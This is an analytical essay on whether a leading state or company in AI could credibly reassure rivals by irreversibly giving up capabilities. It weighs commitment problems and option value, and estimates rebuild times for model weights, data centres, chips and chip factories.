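# Irreversible restraint in AI: why giving up a capability is believed, and why leaders rarely do it

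## Why giving up a capability is believed, and what it costs

Irreversible restraint is the deliberate surrender of a capability in a way that its owner cannot quickly undo. In artificial intelligence, the state or company with the most capable systems might destroy every copy of a trained model, or the data centres it would need to train a stronger one. The idea comes from bargaining theory and arms control. When a government that leads in some weapon promises not to exploit its lead, its rivals may doubt the promise. Destroying the weapon makes the promise believable, because the government cannot use a weapon that no longer exists. But the government must then do without the weapon, whatever its rivals do.

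The state or company with the most capable AI is the leader, and its closest rival is the follower. Among states, the usual pair is the United States and China. The leader's position is frightening because it might bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Nobody knows whether AI can confer one. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure its adversaries, point out that the holder would have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory strike to below disastrous levels, which would be hard against a nuclear power. But a rival government could be frightened enough to act without knowing whether such an advantage is possible.

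### The commitment problem

Suppose a well-meaning leader expects to have far more powerful AI than anyone else within a few years, and promises the follower that it will never use that AI to threaten the follower's survival. The follower may believe that the leader's government means this today. But it needs to know what will hold that government, or the one after it, to the promise once the follower is too weak to punish a breach. If nothing will, the follower's best chance to protect itself is now, while it is still strong enough to attack or close enough to race.

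This is a commitment problem. Both sides would gain from a deal, but the follower cannot trust the leader to keep it once the leader's power has grown. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both sides would prefer such a guarantee to war, but both know it becomes worthless once the rising side dominates. So a declining state may launch a preventive attack to stop its rival from becoming stronger.

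*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) examines why states go to war when there is always some peaceful settlement that both sides would prefer, since war destroys part of what they are fighting over. Bluffing and bad information can explain why states sometimes miss that settlement. But Powell found that war can still break out even if each side is assumed to know everything relevant about the other, because the settlement that would keep the peace depends on future conduct that nobody can enforce.

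His model has two states dividing a stream of benefits, one unit in each period. Either can use force at any time to lock in a share of the stream, though fighting destroys some of it. State 1 is growing stronger. To keep the peace, it must offer state 2 at least as much as state 2 could win by fighting now. State 1 can hand over all of today's benefits, but it can't credibly promise all future benefits, because state 2 knows that a stronger state 1 will never settle for less than it could then take by force. State 2 fights if today's benefits plus the future benefits state 1 can credibly promise come to less than state 2 could win by fighting now.

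In symbols, let B be the value of the whole stream, M₁(t) and M₂(t) what each state can secure by force at time t, and δ the weight that both put on the next period relative to this one. Bargaining breaks down when

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side is how much the rising state's power grows in one period. The right side is what peace saves, which is the total minus what the two states could each take by force. War comes when the rising state's power grows by more than peace saves.

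A special case makes the condition easier to understand. Suppose the rising side's chance of winning a war is about to go up by Δ, and a war would destroy a fraction d of the prize. If both sides care about the future nearly as much as the present, the declining side attacks when Δ(1 − d) > d. The shift has to exceed 25 percentage points if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, and no shift is big enough if war would destroy half, since a probability cannot rise by more than 100 points. The danger of attack therefore comes from large, sudden shifts combined with wars that would destroy little of the prize.

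AI could supply the sudden shift. If AI systems speed up the building of better AI systems, a small lead might quickly become an enormous one. Nuclear weapons, however, discourage an attack by making it ruinous. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that a follower would strike. Policymakers may go on treating superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centres over something that looks harmless. But they also think a government might run the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see the other side's AI improving explosively.

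Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They thought a leader was more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its monopoly on human-level AI than a follower was to start one to prevent such a monopoly. The case for reassuring a frightened follower, the attacker in the standard story, therefore rests on a danger that they consider small, and smaller than the danger of an attack by a leader afraid of losing its place.

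A milder response for the follower is to race. Patell and Guest mention the risk that frightened governments will develop and deploy AI more recklessly to keep up. The incentive to race depends on what each side expects from racing. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, offers a simple model in which the chance of human extinction is 50% if your side builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A side that expects the other to rush has a reason to rush as well. A side that expects restraint would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction by rushing, and may well prefer to hold back even without a treaty. Under these assumptions, a promise to go slowly needs little enforcement, since whoever breaks it endangers itself.

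This is a reason not to treat every AI race as hopeless, but it only helps if both sides see the danger. Carlsmith concedes that a government that doesn't believe in the risk will rush regardless. The follower cannot verify whether the leader's current government believes in the risk, or whether the next one will.

### The power to bind oneself

The classic account of how to make a promise binding is *An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Schelling (1956). Its central paradox is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Much later, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he had the idea as a graduate student while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, and then saw it repeatedly in the foreign-aid and military negotiations of the Marshall Plan years.

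Schelling's best-known illustration concerns a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that the limit is $16,000. Simply saying so achieves little. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 for paying more than $16,000, then buying the house at $16,001 would cost $21,001, more than it is worth to the buyer. The seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling reasons that a true statement is easier to prove than a false one, so a person who wants others to believe something should make it true.

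The buyer in that story uses self-binding to pressure the other side. A leader offering restraint wants to reassure, which Schelling treated separately, under the heading of promises. An agreement needs a promise whenever it leaves someone an incentive to cheat. Being able to make one is an advantage, though it may not look like one. Law textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges, and without it nobody would lend the firm money. Schelling also describes a kidnapper who would like to let the victim go. The victim would gladly swear never to inform the police, and both would be better off if the oath were binding, but they may search desperately for a way to bind it and find none. Schelling suggests that the victim might commit some shameful act in front of the kidnapper, as security for future silence.

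Schelling came very close to the subject of AI restraint when he wrote that two countries that want to agree not to make military use of an island may have to destroy the usefulness of the island itself. Neither country then has to trust the other's promise not to use the island, because it is no longer useful to either of them.

Schelling argued that the other side has to see and understand a commitment, or it is a needless surrender of flexibility. A commitment that a third party can cancel is weaker than it looks, because the seller of the house could offer the holder of the bet a little money to call it off. Terms have to refer to something observable, even if it is only a stand-in for what the parties care about. Where neither side will trust the other on a large matter, they can divide it into small ones, so that each risks little at any moment and both can see the value of continuing.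 He also noted that people and nations have no simple, universal way of committing themselves, but a range of devices, most of them ambiguous or only occasionally available.

### Sunk costs, tied hands and foreclosure

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, sorted the devices that states use into two types. A government sinks costs when it incurs them at the outset, whatever it does later; the usual example is mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it arranges to incur costs later if it breaks its word, typically because voters or other domestic audiences will punish it, which political scientists call an audience cost. The two types can overlap in practice. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, observed that mobilisation both sinks costs and ties hands, because it costs money regardless and also improves the odds of winning a war.

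Fearon was mainly interested in how a state shows that it is willing to fight. Patell and Guest asked whether the same devices would help an AI leader show that it is peaceful, and they found sunk costs nearly useless. A peaceful leader would spend a lot to avoid a preventive attack, but one that secretly plans to dominate everyone would spend at least as much, because surviving the vulnerable period would bring it all the benefits of peace and the spoils of domination too. The aggressive leader will therefore match whatever the peaceful one spends, and the follower learns nothing from the spending.

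Tied hands do better in principle, because the penalty falls only on a leader that breaks its promise. But the penalty has to exceed the gain from breaking the promise, and here that gain might be lasting supremacy. Patell and Guest name two problems that AI makes worse. The first is the power shift problem, in which penalties that look heavy today may be trivial to a state that has pulled far ahead. Foreign governments punish a broken promise by refusing to deal with the state later, which matters little if it no longer needs them, and voters at home may not mind a broken promise to an adversary if they benefit from it. The second is the type shift problem. Officials change, and the same officials can want different things once dominance is within reach, so even perfect knowledge of the leader's present intentions would be little help in predicting whether it will keep its promise.

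Foreclosure means removing the capability itself. Patell and Guest, who discuss such guarantees as a possible American policy, treat it as an especially strong way of tying hands, in Schelling's sense. The follower only has to judge whether the capability is really gone and how soon the leader could get it back, whereas with other ways of tying hands it has to estimate the penalty for breaking the commitment, the temptation to break it and the character of some future government.

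These methods also differ in what the leader loses. A leader that ties its hands incurs no penalty if it keeps its word, and one that sinks costs loses money but keeps its capability. Foreclosure takes the capability from honest and dishonest leaders alike, even though an honest leader may have wanted it only for protection.

### Rebuild time

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, complained that environmental law relies on the idea of irreversibility without defining it properly. He pointed out that any loss is in some sense irreversible, because time runs one way. Almost nothing in technology is strictly irreversible, since people who have built a thing once can usually build it again. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* proposes treating reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends partly on whether an effect would fade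 by itself and partly on whether someone could deliberately undo it.

The natural measure for a surrendered capability is rebuild time, or how long the owner would need to regain it. A step that takes a week to reverse is a pause, but one that takes ten years is close to permanent for most purposes, because the rivalry will have changed by then. Patell and Guest make the related point that, to be reassured, a follower that expects to eventually catch up needs the leader's restraint to last only until it does.

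Rebuild time also shows why the two sides want different things. A follower can relax if rebuilding would take the leader longer than the follower needs to notice the work and respond to it. The leader's worry is breakout, a rapid or secret advance by someone else beyond the limits of an agreement. It can afford to give something up if it could rebuild within its response window, the time it has to detect a breakout and answer it before the breakout becomes decisive. Write R for rebuild time, F for the time the follower needs and W for the leader's response window. Both can be content only if

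F < R < W

Good inspection helps both sides because it lets the follower react sooner and gives the leader earlier warning. Where inspection is poor, F may be longer than W, and no rebuild time will suit both sides. The leader then has to choose between being believed and being protected.

### What a kept capability is worth

Economists can put a value on keeping a choice open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness whose value is uncertain. Development destroys the wilderness permanently, while preservation leaves development possible later. They showed that if the decision-maker expects to learn more, preservation is worth more than its expected benefits. The extra value comes entirely from being able to act on what one learns, so it exists even if the decision-maker doesn't mind risk.

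Suppose developing a valley is worth 10, and the untouched valley will prove to be worth either 0 or 18, with even odds. The untouched valley is worth 9 on average, so a planner who had to decide today would build and get 10. A planner who can first learn the valley's value will build if it is 0 and preserve the valley if it is 18, for an average of 14. Ignoring any loss from the delay, the chance to find out first is worth 4.

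Arrow and Fisher's extra value is called quasi-option value. Dixit and Pindyck (1995), in *The New Option View of Investment*, present the parallel idea for business: a firm that sinks money into a plant gives up the possibility of waiting for news, and should count that loss among the plant's costs. The two measures are not quite the same, and Traeger (2013) compares them in *What's the Option?*, but both deal with irreversible changes whose costs and benefits are uncertain. Here, "option value" refers to either. According to *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016), Arrow and Fisher themselves acknowledged that the idea applies wherever uncertainty, information and irreversibility affect a decision.

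An AI leader that destroys a capability is in the developer's position because it takes a step it cannot soon reverse, before it knows how the rivalry will turn out. Keeping the capability in reserve is a valuable hedge because three things might happen.

The follower might cheat. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes some ways to do so. A state that expects a ban could stockpile chips beforehand, refuse to let inspectors into its military data centres, or hide a research programme inside them. A leader that has kept its capability can respond, but one that has destroyed it must first rebuild while the follower is already advancing.

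Giving up a capability can also create a new commitment problem with the roles reversed. The follower becomes relatively stronger, and the leader now needs assurance that the follower won't exploit that. Powell studies bargaining over things that are themselves sources of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Building on an earlier model of Fearon's, he shows that states can avoid war when each concession shifts the military balance only a little, but that bargaining can collapse when one concession shifts it sharply, as the loss of a mountain pass might. This is a second reason to follow Schelling's advice to proceed in small pieces. It is also a reason to avoid a single dramatic act of destruction, even though such an act is the most likely to impress a follower.

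A third party might catch up, because an agreement between the leader and the follower binds nobody else and the cost of entry keeps falling. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at a factor of 3, a training run that only a leader can afford now would need about a ninth of the computing power in two years. Similarly, Carlsmith points out that if a developer drops out of the race altogether, those who stay in continue to pose the risks it was trying to avoid.

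The leader might also have misjudged the threat. Giving up the capability achieves nothing if it proves less alarming than everyone supposed, or if the follower never meant to attack. Or another danger may appear that the capability would have helped to meet. Rendall and colleagues note that AI can strengthen cyber defence as well as undermine it, so a leader that gives up its most capable systems out of fear of what they might do could later be short of defences.

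People who invoke option value often leave out its limit. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, explains that delay can improve a decision if further information can settle the uncertainty, but gains nothing if no information can. The value of an AI hedge therefore depends on whether the leader will learn about cheating or a new threat in time to use the hedge. It is worth very little if the leader learns of a rival's breakout only after the rival has won.

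### Choices that close by themselves

Keeping a capability is not always the cautious course, because the option of restraint may not be available later. A leader can therefore lose freedom by building and keeping everything, although the three contingencies make it seem that only giving things up has this effect.

Barnett lists fifteen pathways by which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development and grades each by how hard it would be to reverse. He rates four as reversible, including states refusing to accept international verification, and six as difficult to reverse, including AI chips spreading too widely for anyone to track. He rates the remaining five as almost impossible to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, a shift to a far more efficient way of building AI, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release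 of models that act autonomously. Barnett considers a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause disaster directly, could substantially help to build a model that would, or could be modified to do either.

The grading reflects the hardware needed to train, run and store a model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, but running it may take only a few. The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, come to about one terabyte for the leading openly available models and would fit on an ordinary disk. Once such a model exists, Barnett argues, its owner may be unable to prove to other states that it has deleted every copy, even if it has. This matters for foreclosure because Schelling's condition was that the other side must be able to see the sacrifice. A leader that deletes a model in good faith may lose it and still not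 be believed. Declining to build the model is easier to demonstrate, because inspectors can count large data centres.

A leader that goes on building AI "to keep its options open" may be giving up another option that could be harder to recover. Carlsmith proposes working now on what he calls building the brakes, which means putting governments and companies in a position to restrain AI development later if the evidence demands it. One of his main worries about using the brakes is that restraint might unwisely cede ground to authoritarian rivals. Another is that collective restraint might concentrate power over AI in too few hands. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* warns more generally that delay can gradually reduce the benefits of acting, or mean missing the chance altogether.

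None of this tips the balance for every case. It does mean that "preserve option value" is incomplete advice until someone says which option.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. They are not estimates of anything, and serve only to show how the considerations trade off.

Suppose a leader has agreed to stop advancing a dangerous capability and can either pause, keeping the capability in reserve, or destroy it. A preventive attack by the follower would cause the leader a loss of 100. The chance of an attack is 12% if the leader pauses, because the follower fears that the pause will end, and 4% if the leader destroys the capability. Destroying it therefore reduces the leader's expected loss from an attack by 8, from 12 to 4.

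Against that, there is some probability q that the leader will need the capability back, through any of the three contingencies. If it still has the capability when the need arises, it loses 15. If it does not, it loses 60. The total expected losses are:

- keep: 12 + 15q
- destroy: 4 + 60q

Destroying the capability is better when 4 + 60q is less than 12 + 15q, where q is the leader's estimate of the chance that it will need the capability. This holds when q is below about 17.8%, so a leader that puts the chance at 10% should destroy the capability.

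That calculation assumes that q is the same either way, which is generous to destruction. A follower that knows the leader cannot respond has more reason to cheat. Suppose destruction raises q from 10% to 20%:

| Chance of needing the capability | Expected loss if kept | Expected loss if destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% either way | 12 + 1.5 = 13.5 | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| 10% if kept, 20% if destroyed | 12 + 1.5 = 13.5 | 4 + 12 = 16 |

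Destruction is now no longer worthwhile, although the follower is exactly as reassured as before. q does not have to double for this to happen. With these figures, destruction stops being worthwhile once it raises q from 10% to a little under 16%.

For the general rule, let A be the cost of an attack. Let p stand for the chance of an attack, q for the chance of needing the capability, and L for the loss when the need arises, each with a subscript K if the leader keeps the capability and D if it destroys it. The leader should destroy it when

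(p_K − p_D)A > q_D L_D − q_K L_K

Under this rule, giving up the capability is worthwhile if doing so lowers the expected loss from an attack by more than it raises the expected loss from facing a threat without it. If q is the same in both cases, the rule reduces to q < (p_K − p_D)A / (L_D − L_K), which gives the 17.8% figure.

It helps to split the right-hand side into two parts:

q_K(L_D − L_K) + (q_D − q_K)L_D

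The first part of the loss is the leader's insurance against trouble that would have come anyway. The second is the extra trouble that arises because the leader's weakness encourages others to cheat. In the example, these losses are 4.5 and 6, against a benefit of 8. The bargain would be worthwhile if the leader lost only the insurance, but the added cheating brings the total loss to 10.5. Inspection that made cheating harder could make the bargain worthwhile without any change to the capability.

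The rule is very sensitive to the chance of attack, which is the quantity people know least about. If Burdette and Demelash are right that preventive war over AI is unlikely, 12% is probably too high. Cutting both attack probabilities to a quarter, to 3% and 1%, reduces the benefit of destruction from 8 to 2. Destruction is then worthwhile only if q is below about 4.4%, even assuming it invites no cheating. So a leader who very much wants to reassure a rival can still be right to keep the capability, because the rival was never likely to attack.

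The rule leaves out one reason to keep a capability and one reason to give it up. A capability usually has peaceful uses, which the leader would also lose. In the case where q is 10% either way, peaceful uses worth more than 3.5 would make keeping it the better choice. But a dangerous capability may also be risky to hold, because of theft, accident or loss of control over the system. Avoiding that risk is a further benefit of giving the capability up, so it belongs on the left-hand side. If Barnett's account of dangerous models is right, this benefit could outweigh everything else in the sum.

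A shorter rebuild time lowers L_D, because the leader spends less time exposed, but it also raises p_D, because the follower knows that the capability could soon be back. Suppose the leader takes a half-measure, dismantling the capability so that it could be rebuilt in a moderate time, and this puts the chance of an attack at 8% and the loss in time of need at 30. With q at 10%, the expected loss is 11, slightly worse than the 10 for outright destruction. With q at 20%, it is 14, against 16 for destruction and 13.5 for a leader that kept everything and faced a q of only 10%. The half-measure is not the best option in either case, but it is close to the best in both. Whether a real half-measure would behave like this depends on how quickly followers lose confidence as rebuild time shortens, which is likely to differ between a model, a data centre and a chip factory.

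## What an AI leader could give up, and how long it would take to rebuild

An AI capability has several parts, and a leader could give up one while keeping the others. Developers use algorithms, skilled staff and a data centre full of specialised chips to produce a set of model weights, and the chips come from a few very expensive factories. The leader can use whatever it keeps to rebuild what it gave up, so deleting a model gives up little if the data centre that trained it is still running. Demolishing the data centre also gives up less if the leader has kept the chips.

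### Irreversibility as a matter of degree

Member states of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty adopted irreversibility as a principle of disarmament in 2000 and reaffirmed it in 2010. Ford (2024), in *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that irreversibility in any strong sense is a fiction. A country that once built nuclear weapons from scratch could do so again far more easily, because everybody now knows that it is possible and many people understand the basics. A 2022 report from Wilton Park, a British conference centre for diplomats, had suggested that disarmament would be irreversible only if the world eliminated all fissile material and abandoned nuclear fission. Ford, a former State Department official, thought disarmament could be reversed even then. He finds it more useful to ask how hard rearming would be, how long it would take, what it would cost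 and how much a country would want to stay disarmed.

Ford's own evidence complicates the claim that building something is far easier the second time. After the Cold War, the United States shrank its warhead industry until it could only maintain the existing arsenal, and Ford describes restoring that industry as difficult, slow and expensive. American scientists still knew how a bomb works, but the country no longer had the industry to make many more. Disarmament can't be permanent while that knowledge survives, but rearmament can still be slow. An AI leader's rebuild time would likewise depend mostly on the hardware it had given up.

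Ford also doubts that technical measures are the main reason disarmament lasts. Argentina and Brazil ended their nuclear programmes after moving from military rule to democracy, and South Africa dismantled its weapons as apartheid ended and the communist threat in the region faded. A rival can use rebuild time to judge how soon a leader could go back on its word, but not whether the leader will want to.

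### Model weights

Giving up a model means deleting its weights, including every backup. Inspectors could watch the developer wipe a disk and check that it was empty, but they could not rule out copies on disks they had not been shown. If one copy survives, rebuilding takes only as long as loading that copy onto suitable chips.

Even if the follower believes that every copy is gone, the leader can train the model again. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. The original run took OpenAI 90 to 100 days. Replacing a deleted model of that size would therefore take less than a twentieth of the site's capacity for a month. A current frontier model needs a much larger run, and the developer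 would also have to repeat the training that follows it. But the developer already knows that its method works and can skip the failed experiments. Three months seems a reasonable guess for how long a leader would need to rebuild a frontier model if it kept its data centres, data and code.

The leader could also replace the deleted model with another developer's. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Other firms may also have distilled the deleted model, which means training their own systems on its answers, and those systems would remain after the deletion.

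Deleting a model restrains the leader more if it also gives up its data centres, since it then has nothing to retrain on. The deletion itself might also slow the rebuilding. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes that US firms use AI to speed up work on their next models, so a laboratory that had deleted its best model would have less help in replacing it.

### Chips and data centres

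A leader could switch a data centre off, remove the chips, or demolish the site and destroy the chips too. A rival could fairly easily detect a shutdown, because a large running site gives off a lot of heat, but the owner could probably reverse it within days.

The fastest completed build is Colossus 1, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the first visible work to 24 April 2024. By 2 September, 131 days later, the site had the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. xAI gives a figure of 122 days in *Our gigafactory of compute* and says others had told it to expect 24 months. xAI saved time by converting a former Electrolux building.

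Larger sites take longer. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to a gigawatt of total power, with xAI's 12-month plan for Colossus 2 at the fast end. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, workers began clearing land on 28 February 2025, and the site could supply its computing equipment with 490 megawatts by 6 April 2026 and 946 by 15 June. Total power, which includes cooling and other overheads, is typically about 1.3 times as high, so the site probably passed a gigawatt 13 to 16 months after work began, rather than the planned 12. That was still unusually quick. A 1.4-gigawatt site for OpenAI in Michigan was at the foundation stage in March 2026, and Epoch AI projected completion in late 2028.

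All these times assume that the builder can buy chips. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of server power costs about $44 billion, including about $30 billion for computing hardware, so a leader that demolishes the building and keeps the chips has given up the cheaper part. Epoch AI also estimated that customers worldwide had received the equivalent of about 15 million H100s by late 2025. Colossus 2 now has the equivalent of about 1.1 million. A leader that scrapped the chips from one such site could replace them from new production or from its other sites. If it scrapped all its chips, it would have to wait for factories to make a large share of several years' output again.

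Rivals can find the largest sites without anyone's permission, because the cooling equipment is visible from space. They would struggle to confirm that there are no others. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* warns that sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find and may add up to a significant total. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, a 100-megawatt site would have the computing power of about 118,000 H100s, more than the world's largest AI data centre had in September 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the group's public tracking covered 44% of the world's AI computing power in September 2026. Inspectors on the ground could do better, but only at the sites they knew about.

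The same observers could spot a leader rebuilding. When it dates new sites, Epoch AI assumes that 150 days usually pass between a finished roof and first operation, so a rival who saw the finished roof would have about five months' warning. But a conversion of an existing building, like Colossus 1, has no new roof to watch for, and xAI finished that one in less than 150 days.

Rebuild time also shrinks as algorithms improve. Even at the slowest rate of progress that Barnett cites, a job that needs all of Colossus 2 today would need the equivalent of about 124,000 H100s two years from now, not much more than xAI assembled in its first 131 days in Memphis. But a leader that recovers an old capability does not thereby regain its old position. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If others kept building at that pace,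 the record would more than quadruple in the 15 months a builder spent replacing a record-sized site.

China could not easily keep up that pace today. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Chinese developers have made up part of the difference by using American chips in other countries, but a US rule has restricted this since 19 November 2026. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

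### Chip factories

Dismantling chip factories would be the slowest step to reverse. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, began building its first Arizona factory in April 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024, about three and a half years later. Its factory in Kumamoto, Japan, which makes older types of chip, took from April 2022 to December 2024. TSMC had experience building factories and suppliers ready to equip both plants, so a leader whose suppliers had also closed would need longer.

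A rival could fairly easily confirm that advanced chip factories had closed, because they are huge and few, and all of them depend on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. The United States could close plants on its own soil or stop American firms from buying chips, but most of the factories that matter are in Taiwan, and it would need Taiwan's consent to close those. Existing chips would also keep working, so closing factories would limit the leader's growth for years before it reduced what the leader can already do. That makes it a poor way to calm a follower who is frightened now.

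### Knowledge and the people who have it

A leader cannot give up its knowledge of an algorithm. It could destroy its code and documents, but its researchers would remember the main ideas, and researchers elsewhere already know many of them. No inspector can confirm that a person has forgotten something. The leader could instead cancel its advantage by publishing everything it knows. Publication would be easy to confirm, but it would also help every third party and could never be undone. A more realistic offer is to stop doing new research, although a rival would struggle to check that small experiments had ended.

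A leader can give up staff more easily than ideas. It could close a laboratory and bar its researchers from similar work, and a rival could track many of them through their publications and new jobs, though not those who joined a secret programme. The leader might reassemble the core of a team within months if the researchers stayed in the industry, but if they left, their skills would go out of date and training replacements could take years. These are guesses, since no frontier laboratory has disbanded itself to reassure a rival.

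Some of the dispersed researchers might go to work for the follower. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists returning researchers, along with espionage, smuggled chips and distillation, among the ways Chinese developers benefit from American AI. China also has many researchers of its own. It produces 23.2% of the world's AI publications, and the flow of AI specialists to the United States has fallen steeply, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

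### The American lead in months

How long the leader can take to rebuild without losing its lead depends on how soon someone else would reach the same level. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. It was the most capable Chinese model the centre had evaluated.

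DeepSeek estimated the gap at three to six months. Much of the difference between its estimate and CAISI's comes from the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek reported, its model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that are not public. Its estimate is probably the better guide, although it comes from one of the two governments in the race. In August 2026 NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported a study by the UK's AI Security Institute that put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

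These figures compare released models, so they miss whatever either side keeps private. They also measure the gap while both sides are still trying to advance. For tilmanr and Schaeffer, the important question is how the gap would change if the United States slowed down. To the extent that Chinese developers learn from American models, a leader that stopped producing better ones would also slow its follower, and a seven-month gap might take longer than seven months to close. There is some evidence for this. A person familiar with the Chinese developer Z.AI told The Business Times that safeguards against distillation had helped delay its next flagship model, which it had planned to release in November 2026.

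A leader could retrain a deleted model or repeat the Colossus 1 build within seven months. A gigawatt site would take longer, and a chip factory much longer. If the leader demolished its large data centres and the follower secretly carried on, the follower could catch up before the leader had rebuilt. This is why the length of the restart delay matters so much in proposals for a US-China pause.

Build times also affect how quickly a party needs to be able to leave an agreement. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines a country outside an agreement that has acquired enough chips to match the leading members and is starting to build. Finke recommends that members be able to withdraw at four months' notice so that they have time to stay ahead, citing the four-month record and the 12-month gigawatt plan. The recommendation assumes builds will not get faster,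 though Finke acknowledges that they might.

### Locks that need several keys

A lock on the chips could prevent the leader from using them on its own while leaving the hardware intact. *Part III* of a study for the British research agency ARIA (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how governments might use a technology called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Each AI chip would share a tamper-resistant enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", which could report what the chip had done and restrict what it did next. Tampering with the enclosure would disable the device.

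The parties could share control of the chips by making each one depend on an operating licence that expires unless all of them renew it. Finke describes arrangements in which signatories hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any one of them can halt development by withholding its key. Restarting would then require everyone's consent.

Neither side would trust a lock that the other had designed. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. One of their remedies is to design the lock jointly. Another is to fit two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and have the device shut down if their outputs differ. They also want inspectors to test a random sample of finished devices. If a cheat slips n compromised chips into production, and inspectors test a fraction p of all chips and recognise any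 bad one they test, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Testing one chip in a thousand gives a 63% chance of exposing a batch of 1,000 bad chips. The chance falls to about 10% for a batch of 100, and to 0.1% for a single chip. Sampling therefore helps to prevent secret training of a frontier model, which would take many compromised chips, but smuggling a finished model out of locked hardware might take only one. The parties would also have to register or retire existing powerful chips that lack locks.

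In April 2025 Aarne and Petrie still called all this a proposed technology. Commercial security modules provide some of its features, but their makers did not design them to withstand a hostile government. In 2026 Finke hoped for shared keys but planned for an agreement without them.

A leader can recover a locked capability almost immediately if everyone consents. Otherwise it must break the locks or make unlocked chips, which could take years. If a third country catches up or a new danger appears, both sides may want to unlock, and the leader is much better off than if it had destroyed its chips. If the follower cheats, it will refuse to unlock the leader's chips, and the lock protects the leader only by letting it freeze the follower's locked chips in return. A follower could also demand concessions for its consent in an emergency that threatened both. Proposals to hold compute in escrow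 also aim to preserve hardware while ending its owner's sole control over it.

### The steps in order of rebuild time

In general, the steps that take longest to reverse are also the easiest to confirm. Switching off a data centre is an exception, because a rival can observe it but the owner can undo it quickly. The times for switching off, retraining, dispersing staff and replacing chips are rough guesses.

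| Step | Rebuild time | Can a rival confirm it? | Who else could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up algorithms | None, because the knowledge remains | No | Researchers in many countries |
| Switch off a data centre | Days | Yes, if it is large | Owners of other data centres |
| Delete model weights | Hours from a hidden copy; about three months by retraining | Hardly at all | Open-weight developers, about four months behind in 2026 |
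| Disperse skilled staff | Months, or years if they leave the field | Partly | Other firms, and China's own researchers |
| Demolish a data centre while chips remain on sale | Four months for the fastest conversion (2024); 13 to 16 months for the fastest gigawatt build (2025–26); often longer | Yes, if it is large | China, at a much smaller scale |
| Destroy all the leader's chips | A year or more | Only with a reliable register of chips | Foreign owners of chips |
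| Dismantle chip factories | About three to four years | Yes | Mainly Taiwan |
| Lock chips with shared keys | Almost none with consent; perhaps years without it | Yes, if both sides trust the lock, which nobody has yet built to that standard | Makers and owners of unlocked chips |

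## A proposal that the United States make itself unable to dominate rivals with AI

A leader in AI could keep its models, chips and data centres and give up only one way of using them. Patell and Guest examined this possibility for the United States. They define "restraint" as a strategy in which the country would not threaten the survival of rival states, even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage that made destroying them easy. They call such destruction "trampling".

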